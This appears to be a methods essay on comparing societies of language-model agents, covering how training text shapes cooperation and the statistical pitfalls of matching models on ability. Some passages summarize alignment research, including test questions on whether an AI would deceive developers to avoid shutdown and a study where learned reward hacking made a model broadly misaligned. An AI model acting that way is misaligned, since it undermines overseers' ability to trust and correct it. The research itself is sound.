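Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, compared whole populations of agents. They had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play the Red-Black Game, in which two teams play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and teammates debate each move before voting. From 10,000 games, they selected reasoning and speeches in which an agent chose to cooperate and justified that choice by appealing to the collective good. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on this text.

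The test took place in Sugarscape, a simulated grid where agents need both sugar and spice to live and must trade for whichever they lack. One population of 100 agents ran on the original Qwen and another on the fine-tuned version. All the agents had the same prompt, which cast them as exploiters.

| Outcome | Original Qwen3-14B | Fine-tuned Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions that ended in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
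| Deaths from old age instead of starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan in time steps | 44.3 | 72.4 |
| Average wealth at death | 47.5 | 144.6 |

The training text contained no Sugarscape games, so the agents can't have copied their trades from it. But agents must write their trade offers in a strict data format, so formatting errors could explain some of the original model's failed trades. Training on a stronger model's replies could have improved Qwen's formatting or bargaining as well as its norms.

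Hsing and colleagues argue that ability alone doesn't explain their results, because the fine-tuned Qwen was better than Kimi-K2 at winning over its teammates in the Red-Black Game, even when they prompted Kimi-K2 to cooperate. This is evidence against the idea that any more capable model would have done as well. But Qwen's own abilities may have changed during fine-tuning, and checking this would require testing it before and after. The share of valid trade offers in each population would be an especially helpful measure.

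The researchers also suggest that fine-tuning gave the agents a disposition that changes their beliefs. Each agent had a moral leaning score from −1 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism). Both populations started at −0.8, and the fine-tuned agents moved up by 0.046, so by this measure they remained almost as selfish as before, even though they traded far more.

In the Red-Black Game, one fine-tuned agent among four ordinary Qwen agents raised the team's cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2%. When that agent could announce its vote but not argue for it, cooperation was only 38%. One agent's training text can therefore influence agents that never read it, mostly through what the trained agent says to them.

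### Changing the text from the start of training

Fine-tuning trains a model on a small amount of extra text after it has already learned most of its habits. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. Each model answered 4,174 questions about how an AI assistant would act in a difficult situation, such as whether it would deceive its developers to avoid a shutdown. Each question had one acceptable answer and one "misaligned" answer, in which the AI pursued its own ends.

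The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer before assistant training. The added documents covered the situations in the main questions but not those in the held-out questions.

| Text about AI in training | Main questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
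| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guesses at random would choose the misaligned answer half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% may only show a weaker preference for the aligned answer. The fall to 9% is much more convincing. The added documents, about 1% of the training text, included research papers and news as well as science fiction and film plots, so these figures don't isolate the influence of fiction.

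Ability fell slightly. After assistant training, the model that had read about well-behaved AI averaged 0.45 on seven ability tests, compared with 0.49 for the model trained on ordinary text. It scored 11 points lower on each of two tests of science and everyday reasoning. But when Tice and colleagues added similar documents only in the last 1% of training before the assistant stage, those two scores fell by 2 and 3 points. After assistant training, that model chose the misaligned answer 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for the model that had read such documents throughout. The loss of ability is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the effect on misaligned answers.

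All these tests used single models answering single questions, and the researchers trained each version only once. A model that picks the honest answer when given two options might still deceive another agent in a simulated town.

Studies of moral training text also tend to use single models. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) generated training examples from two formulas, one purely self-interested and one with an added moral term. In trust games, the model trained on the moral examples invested at a rate of 0.99 and reciprocated at 0.88. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the examples contained choices as well as values. The researchers warn that their small, narrow set of examples may have introduced biases. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares ordinary documents that favour compassion for animals with question-and-answer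 pairs of similar content, to test whether the documents affect a model's values more broadly.

### When later training cancels the text

A company's later training can cancel what the pretraining text taught. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. Following the charter often meant choosing a more expensive ship. The model then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice.

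In later tests where profit conflicted with the charter, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the training but changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour profit over the charter. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Two companies could therefore use pretraining text with the same norms but end up with very different agents because of a small part of the later training. Asking the agents about their values might not reveal the difference.

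Baines and colleagues also found that examples of behaviour strengthened what the model learned from the documents. In another experiment, the later examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. The model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model trained on unrelated documents. This gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' examples of those two rules with general descriptions. The cooperative moves in Liu and colleagues' training text may have mattered for the same reason.

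Changing what a model says also doesn't necessarily change how later training affects it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) added training documents that present reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a scoring system, as acceptable. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to reward hack without behaving badly in other ways. The model did describe reward hacking more favourably, but it still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. The researchers conclude that such documents can predictably steer later learning when they add new associations, but don't easily override old ones. Both studies tested single models.

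### From added text to ordinary web text

The training text in most of these experiments is unusually uniform. Each of Kumar and colleagues' document sets repeats one account of people's motives thousands of times, whereas the web contains many conflicting accounts. Kumar and colleagues did find that stated beliefs shifted when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text, but that result doesn't show what would happen to groups.

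Tice and colleagues' filtering experiment tests the influence of ordinary writing more directly, because it removed existing web text instead of adding new documents. The fall from 45% to 31% suggests that what people write about AI affects how models predict an AI will act. But the major companies' models were probably all trained on a great deal of this writing. It could explain differences between the models' societies only if the companies used noticeably different amounts or kinds of it, or if later training preserved its influence to different degrees.

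The effect of training text can also reverse after assistant training. Before that stage, the model that had read extra documents about misbehaving AI chose misaligned answers most often on the main questions. Afterwards, it chose them less often than the model that had read only ordinary text. So a researcher who knew exactly what a company's model had read could still predict its behaviour wrongly.

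In Hsing and colleagues' results, teams without fine-tuned agents cooperated 62% to 70% of the time when running on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but only 24.8% of the time on Qwen3-14B. People often attribute such gaps between companies' models to training. Hsing and colleagues attribute Llama's cooperation to Meta's post-training, but they note that they neither controlled nor observed it. Their experiment shows that training text can produce a gap this large, but not that it caused the gap between Llama and Qwen.

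No study appears to have trained otherwise similar models on the writing of different cultures and then compared the societies their agents formed. Curvo and colleagues ran their shared-resource simulation with Japanese prompts and found no substantial change in cooperation. They did not change the models' training text, and they call for studies of models trained or fine-tuned in the language in question. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM only on text written before 1913 and tested its understanding of language and its knowledge of historical events. A society of its agents might have noticeably different manners and morals. But the model was trained on only 54 billion tokens, about a tenth as many as Tice and colleagues' models, so comparing it with a modern model would mix a difference in culture with a difference in ability.

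## Matching models and adjusting for what remains

A model trained on old text may differ from a modern one in ability as well as in culture. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of training computation but trained on web text. Talkie scored lower than its twin on average, though the two were similar at understanding language and handling numbers. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 only halved the gap.

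Suppose a town of agents running on talkie cooperated less than a town running on its twin. A researcher could report the whole difference, or try to estimate how much of it would remain if the two models were equally capable. Anyone comparing two companies' models faces the same choice.

### Two questions about one gap

The total effect of replacing one model with another is all the change that the replacement causes in the society. The matched-ability difference is the part that would remain if the models had equal ability. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this kind of quantity a controlled direct effect, because it excludes any effect that passes through a mediator the researcher holds fixed.

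Someone choosing a model for a team of agents usually needs the total effect, since the team will have the model's weaknesses as well as its norms. The matched-ability difference is more useful for judging whether inherited culture played a part, but it can mislead as a measure of the training data's effect. Suppose that web text raises cooperation by 12 points because it makes agents better at working out fair shares, and by another 8 because it contains different norms about sharing. The total effect is 20 points, so reporting the matched-ability difference of 8 as the effect of the training data would leave out more than half of it. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, warn against this mistake because controlling for a mediator blocks part of the effect the analyst wants to estimate.

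Some of talkie's lost ability has little to do with culture. The books and newspapers it was trained on existed only on paper, so software had to transcribe them from scans. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised the figure to 70%. A researcher interested in the norms of 1930 would want to remove the effect of scanning errors in the training data, since they aren't part of anyone's culture.

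### How adjusting can create a gap

Matching on ability can also produce a difference where the training text has no effect at all. Suppose that two things determine a model's ability, its pretraining text and its assistant training, and that only assistant training affects cooperation:

ability = 50 + 10 × (1 for web text, 0 for old text) + T

cooperation = 40 + 2T

Here T is the number of ability points that a model gains from assistant training. If old-text and web-text models receive equal amounts of assistant training on average, their societies cooperate equally. But among models with an ability of 60, a web-text model has had no assistant training and cooperates 40% of the time, while an old-text model needed 10 points of assistant training to reach that ability and cooperates 60% of the time. Matching on ability therefore creates a 20-point gap that could be mistaken for evidence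 that training on old text increases cooperation.

Statisticians call this collider bias. It can arise when the treatment affects the variable used for matching, and something else affects both that variable and the outcome. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) notes that it occurs even in randomised trials. In this example, matching models on assistant training instead of ability would remove the false gap, but companies rarely publish enough detail to do that.

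The same problem affects comparisons limited to societies that survived. Suppose each of two models produces five calm towns with 10 crimes each and five violent ones with 100. The first model's agents manage their energy well, so all ten towns survive, with an average of 55 crimes. The second model's violent towns all die out. Its five surviving towns average 10 crimes, so it looks far more peaceful, though both models produced the same number of violent towns. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a medical example, in which a treatment that saves more weak patients leaves more of them among its survivors. The book's rule of thumb is not to condition on anything the treatment may have changed.

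Researchers who want to compare models at matched ability have to break the rule against adjusting for variables that training changes, because ability is one of them. They therefore need to argue that they have measured everything else that affects both ability and cooperation. They can estimate the total effect of training without adjusting for ability.

### Finding two models of equal ability

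The simplest way to match models is to choose two with nearly the same score on a capability index. How well this works depends on how closely the index tracks the skills the simulation needs. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories.

Suppose the skill needed in a simulated town has a correlation of 0.7 with the index. Among models with the same index score, the standard deviation of that skill will still be √(1 − 0.7²), or 71%, of its value across all models. Matching would therefore shrink the typical skill gap by less than a third. An index that combines many tests may do better, but the simulation may require skills that few of the tests measure.

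The differences that remain can also depend on which company made the model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in benchmark results after removing the general tendency of some models to do better at everything. The next pattern, which was only borderline significant, combined strength at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, with weakness at vision and some mathematics. The five models that fitted it best were all Claude models, and the five that fitted it least were all from OpenAI. A Claude model and an OpenAI model with equal index scores might therefore differ in the skills an agent needs to find the town hall and cast a vote.

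Price is an even rougher guide for matching models. Akkil and colleagues matched the models in Emergence World by cost tier. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) found no consistent difference between two higher-tier and two cheaper models on a social network, because the models within each tier behaved so differently.

A pretest in the same environment is usually better because it measures the skill in question. For example, researchers can give one agent the fishery's rules and ask for the largest safe catch, or have software do half the work, as in Yadav and colleagues' office simulation. But an easy pretest can hide differences. If both models score 100%, one may still fail much sooner when the lake is harder to manage.

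Chance also affects pretest scores. Suppose that one company's models average 50 on a pretest and another's average 80, and a researcher picks a model from each that scored 65. If 80% of the variation within each company reflects real ability and the rest is luck, the best estimates of the two models' real ability are 62 and 68, because the first model was probably lucky and the second unlucky. Retesting both models and using only the new scores would reveal the mismatch.

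### Equal limits that have unequal effects

Memory is easier to equalise than ability, since the scaffold controls how much each agent sees. But the same text limit for every agent leaves wordier models with fewer remembered messages. In the social-network study, an agent on Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 216 words per message and one on GPT-5.4 averaged 96. Token counts for the same text also vary between models. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested long contexts by padding prompts with random tokens, but re-created the padding for only one model's tokeniser. According to the paper, the other models may have received prompts somewhat longer or shorter than intended.

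Counting memory in rounds avoids both problems in short games, where each round takes up a line or two, but it doesn't ensure that the models benefit equally from the history they receive. In one group-reasoning test in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), widening the context lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.55 to 0.33 but helped a stronger Qwen model. A common setting would therefore favour Qwen if it were wide and Llama if it were narrow. History length can also reverse which of two models looks more cooperative, so a result at one common limit may not hold at others.

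Budgets for reasoning have a similar weakness. If every agent may write up to 500 tokens before it acts, a concise model can finish its calculation while a wordier one gets cut off halfway. A limit on running time gives slow models fewer turns, and their speed may depend on how busy the provider's servers are. Researchers can check whether a budget matters by recording how often each model reaches it. If neither model reaches it in more than a few percent of turns, the budget can't explain much of the gap between them.

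### What regression subtracts

When no good match exists, researchers can estimate how cooperation changes with ability across many models and subtract the part of the gap that ability predicts. A regression does this with an equation such as

cooperation = a + τD + βA + γZ + error

D is 1 for the first company's models and 0 for the second's, A is measured ability, and Z is some other feature that affects cooperation. The slope β is the change in cooperation for each extra point of ability, and τ is the difference in cooperation between the two companies' models when A and Z are equal.

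Consider an invented case in which the first company's societies cooperate 25 points more and its models score 10 points higher on ability. If each point of ability adds 1.5 points of cooperation, ability accounts for 15 of the 25 points and leaves 10 unexplained:

remainder = 25 − 1.5 × 10 = 10

It is tempting to attribute those 10 points to culture, but they depend heavily on the slope.

| Cooperation per point of ability | Explained by ability | Remainder |
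|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 10 |
| 2.0 | 20 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 30 | −5 |

A slope estimated from a dozen models could easily have a 95% interval of 0.5 to 2.5. The remainder would then range from 0 to 20 points, even if both gaps were known exactly.

Errors in the ability score tend to make the slope too small. Suppose the true slope is 2.5, so ability explains the whole gap, but only 60% of the variation in scores among each company's models reflects real ability. The regression will then estimate a slope of about 0.6 × 2.5, or 1.5, and leave 10 points of the gap attributed to culture when the right number is zero.

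The slope may also differ between companies. Suppose the first company's model has an ability of 70 and a cooperation rate of 75%, and the second company's model has an ability of 60 and a cooperation rate of 50%. If the slope is 1 for the first company and 2 for the second, the remainder at an ability of 60 is 65 − 50, or 15 points. At an ability of 70, it is 75 − 70, or 5 points. Both answers are correct, so a report of a matched-ability difference should give the ability level it applies to.

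### Features left out of the equation

Researchers seldom measure everything that affects cooperation. If they leave Z out of the regression, the estimated difference between companies becomes

τ + γθ

where θ is the difference in Z between the two companies' models at equal measured ability. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, derives this formula for treatments that apply to whole groups, such as a county's exposure to rising seas. A choice of model that applies to a whole town has the same structure.

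In the invented case, Z could be the valid-action rate. Suppose that at equal ability the first company's agents produce usable replies 8 percentage points more often, and that each of those points adds 1.25 points of recorded cooperation. The bias is then 8 × 1.25, or 10 points, which accounts for the entire remainder and leaves no difference to attribute to the models' norms.

Analysts can also ask how strong an unmeasured feature would have to be to cancel a result. The robustness value that Strezhnev discusses is the share of leftover variation that such a feature would need to explain, in both the treatment and the outcome, to bring the estimate to zero:

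RV = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

For a single estimate, f² is the square of its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) divided by the degrees of freedom. With 12 models, three fitted numbers and an estimate twice its standard error, f² is 4/9 and the robustness value is 48%. Even with that value, the result may be fragile, because companies differ systematically in their assistant training and filters. A feature of this kind might account for 90% of the leftover variation in which company made a model, and it would then need to explain only about 5% of the leftover variation in cooperation to cancel the result.

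A more modest approach is to state a range of plausible assumptions and calculate the results they allow. If earlier experiments support a slope between 1 and 2, the remainder in the invented case is between 5 and 15 points. If differences in valid actions could also have shifted cooperation by up to 4 points in either direction, the range widens to between 1 and 19. The first company's agents still cooperate more, but by an uncertain amount. If the slope could be as high as 2.5, it becomes uncertain which company's agents cooperate more. As *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out, the data alone can't refute the assumption that the bias from omitted variables is zero, so the width of the range depends on what researchers are prepared to assume.

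### Too little overlap and too few independent models

Regression can also produce an estimate when the data contain no comparable models. Suppose one company's models all have abilities between 70 and 85 and another's between 45 and 60. Estimating the difference at matched ability then requires extending one or both companies' fitted lines into a range without data. The real relationship might be a step. In a fishery, for example, cooperation could jump once a model can calculate the safe catch, perhaps at an ability of 65. That jump could explain the entire gap between the companies, but fitting a straight line to models on either side of it would attribute part of the gap to the company.

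Researchers could fill the gap in the data by adding older models from the stronger company and larger ones from the weaker company. Lowering a strong model's reasoning setting can also reduce its ability, though it may change the model's social behaviour in other ways. If the ability ranges still don't overlap, researchers can report the total effect without estimating the difference at matched ability.

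Even a long list of models may contain little independent evidence. If 12 models come from three companies, with four each, and models from the same company have a correlation of 0.6 in their cooperation, the effective number of models is

12 / (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.6) = 4.3

Choosing models from more companies helps. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested ten models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China as self-directed agents. The researchers chose models that varied in size, origin and openness, and found that capability rank did not predict the differences in behaviour. They ran each condition 15 times, but still sampled only ten models. One of them, Apertus-8B, has a fully open training pipeline, so anyone who suspects a cultural cause can look for it in the training text.

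Models from different companies also have training sources in common. Levine and colleagues describe modern models as "all closely related to one another" because all of them learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models had produced. Even talkie learned partly from modern models. Its developers used ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 to train it as a conversation partner, and they acknowledge that this training gives it some anachronistic behaviour. After such training, an earlier, smaller version wrote in lists like a modern web article. If a town of talkie agents were unusually law-abiding, Claude's influence would be one possible reason.

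### Counting runs instead of agents

Agents in the same society react to one another, so their records are not independent. Suppose researchers run five towns of ten agents, and the cooperation rates of any two agents in the same town have a correlation of 0.5. The 50 records then contain as much information as 50 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about nine, independent ones. An analysis that treats them as 50 independent records will give a standard error less than half as large as it should be. The simplest solution is to calculate one result per run and compare the runs.

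Treating each agent as a separate observation makes an estimate look too precise, but it also lowers the robustness value, which makes the estimate look too easy to overturn. The value falls because differences among agents in the same town add to the leftover variation, even though a feature shared by the whole town can't explain them. Strezhnev found that correcting for this in a survey on climate attitudes raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%.

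A useful approximation for the number of runs needed per model is

runs = 15.7 × (s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation between runs of the same model and d is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the 5% significance level, though very small samples need slightly more runs. In one of Liu and colleagues' public goods games with a long history, runs of a single model had a standard deviation of 24 points. With that much variation, it would take about 15 runs per model to detect a 25-point gap and about 90 to detect a 10-point one. If the standard deviation were 5 points, four runs would be enough for the 10-point gap. A remainder after adjustment needs more data than these figures suggest, because the slope is uncertain too.

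Many messages from a single agent don't replace repeated runs. The social-network study deployed one agent per model with otherwise identical settings. The agents wrote messages of widely different lengths, but they also joined different communities and met different users. Running a second agent on each model would help show how much of the difference came from the model.

### Why group size must be equal

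The number of agents can change which outcome a society reaches, and the size of this effect depends on the model. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents settling on a shared word. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. The game gives neither word an advantage. Each agent remembers its last five encounters.

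Flint and colleagues made large groups practical to simulate by avoiding a model call for every move. An agent that remembers up to five encounters has only 1,365 possible memory states. The researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word in every state and simulated the game from these probabilities. This let them run 1,000 complete societies of 24 agents for each combination of four models and 11 word pairs.

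Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" was 60% with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and essentially 100% with a thousand. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". So if a researcher compared ten agents running one model with a hundred running another, group size alone could explain a difference in their results.

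Making the groups equal in size removes that explanation, but the chosen size can still affect the result. Flint and colleagues found that a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", and that groups reversed this preference only when they had at least six members. A study with groups of four would have missed the reversal. Their experiment tested agreement on words, which involves no temptation to cheat, so their figures don't transfer to fisheries or towns. But they argue that researchers can no longer assume, without testing, that group size has a negligible effect on cooperation or deception.

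Group size can also become unequal during a run. Two towns in Emergence World both started with ten agents but soon differed in size as agents died. Researchers could compare such towns over the period before the first death, or have the software replace each dead agent with a new one on the same model. Replacement changes what death means in the simulation, so the version without it is still worth running.

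### A protocol for comparing societies

The comparison should begin with pretests, each run on a fresh agent that will not take part in the society. The table gives examples for a fishery in which five agents share a stock that doubles each month and have an added option to punish.

| Pretest | Example | What a failure can look like in the society |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the rules | The stock is 80 tons. How much can each agent take without shrinking next month's stock? (8 tons) | Greed |
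| Valid actions | Ask for each possible move many times and count the readable replies | Inactivity, or whatever the default move implies |
| Recall | State an agreed quota, add 40 rounds of history and ask for the quota | Broken promises |
| Refusals | Assign each role and request each hostile move | Peace, or tolerance of theft |

Testing each move separately matters because a model may format peaceful moves well and hostile ones badly. Even if 100 replies are all readable, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 replies, all readable. Flint and colleagues included only models that passed a check of task comprehension, which makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation but limits the conclusions to models that pass.

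Next, researchers can equalise what the scaffold controls: group size, roles, prompts, visible rounds, opportunities to act and events in the outside world. Emergence World gives agents live news and internet access, but Akkil and colleagues note that researchers can switch these off to make runs repeatable. Filters are harder to equalise. Researchers can avoid a provider's filter by running an open-weight model on their own computers, but they can't do this with models available only through a company's service.

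Changing the prompt to prevent refusals can alter the task. Flint and colleagues asked their models to predict what "Player 1" would do, partly to avoid triggering safety behaviour. This probably reduced refusals, but a model may predict one choice for a player and make a different one when it is the player. Researchers who use such wording should use it for every model and check whether it changes the behaviour of models that rarely refuse.

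Before the main runs, the researchers should set a retry limit, a default move for failed outputs, and rules for counting refusals and handling societies that die out early. If they choose these rules after seeing the results, they can favour one model without meaning to. They can also plan to run a second set with the opposite default and to calculate upper and lower bounds for refused decisions.

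Researchers can run each whole society several times, using the variation between pilot runs to decide how many runs they need. Giving both models the same sequence of random events, such as bad harvests, removes some of the chance variation from the comparison.

Each model should also run in all four combinations of short or long memory and low or high reasoning. If the gap in cooperation between two models were 25, 22, 27 and 24 points in these conditions, memory and reasoning settings would not explain it well. If the gaps were 25, 3, −10 and 18 points, a claim that one model is more cooperative would have to specify the condition.

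### Predicting what ability would not produce

A cultural explanation is more convincing when it predicts a particular custom than when it predicts more cooperation, which better calculation can also produce. Suppose researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on stories in which the finder of lost property keeps a tenth of its value, and another copy on similar stories in which the finder keeps a quarter. If the first copy's towns adopt a tenth and the second's adopt a quarter, a difference in ability would be a poor explanation, since neither share is easier to calculate or clearly better for the town.

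In the word game used by Flint and colleagues, both words earn the same points, so skill at earning points can't explain why groups chose different words. Given "her" and "his", groups on Qwen and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". But this doesn't prove that pretraining text caused the difference. Individual agents on the four models had nearly identical starting preferences, so the split came from how the models responded to the words they remembered. Flint and colleagues say that pretraining data, later training and the prompt may all contribute to such preferences and are hard to separate. Linking the choice to inherited culture would require changing the pretraining text, as in the invented experiment with lost property.

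Researchers should make the prediction before they see the results, because it is easy to explain a chance difference afterwards with a story about training data. Akkil and colleagues scored their towns on 11 indicators, and the towns' ranking varied by indicator. If two models were identical and the indicators were independent, testing all 11 at the 5% level would still give a 43% chance of at least one significant difference.

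Researchers can also check the match using an outcome that ability should affect but culture should not, such as errors in adding up the town's accounts. If supposedly matched models differ on that outcome, the match has failed, and a difference in ability may also explain a gap in cooperation.

### Native and matched settings

Equal limits can be unfair. If a developer designed a model to keep its reasoning from one turn to the next, a shared scaffold that discards that reasoning removes part of how the model normally works. Limits can also create agents that may never be deployed, such as a strong model with two rounds of memory and no reasoning, and the behaviour of such agents may be of little practical interest.

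Memory settings can substantially change a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official set-up understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. The two settings retained the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. In September, ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark, published results for a newer model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, where the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that uses the provider's own memory features.

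Having both scores prevents a misleading comparison. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard set-up. When both models use that set-up, the gap is 55 points instead of 92, so about two-fifths of the apparent gap came from the scaffold. The puzzles test single agents, but the features involved control what a model remembers, which also matters in a society.

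Scaffolds can also change the differences among several models. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of coding agents, success rates varied by 51.5 points across six models in one scaffold and by 31.5 points across six in another. The two scaffolds may have been tested with different sets of models, which could account for part of the difference.

The best reply to the objection is to run each model in both native and matched settings. Native settings use the memory, reasoning and tools that the model's developer recommends, so they show what a user would get. Matched settings help explain why the models differ. Suppose a 25-point gap in cooperation shrinks to 4 points when both models have the same memory and reasoning limits. The 25-point gap still matters to someone choosing between the two products, but most of it depends on how the models were set up, which leaves much less that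 their training text could explain.
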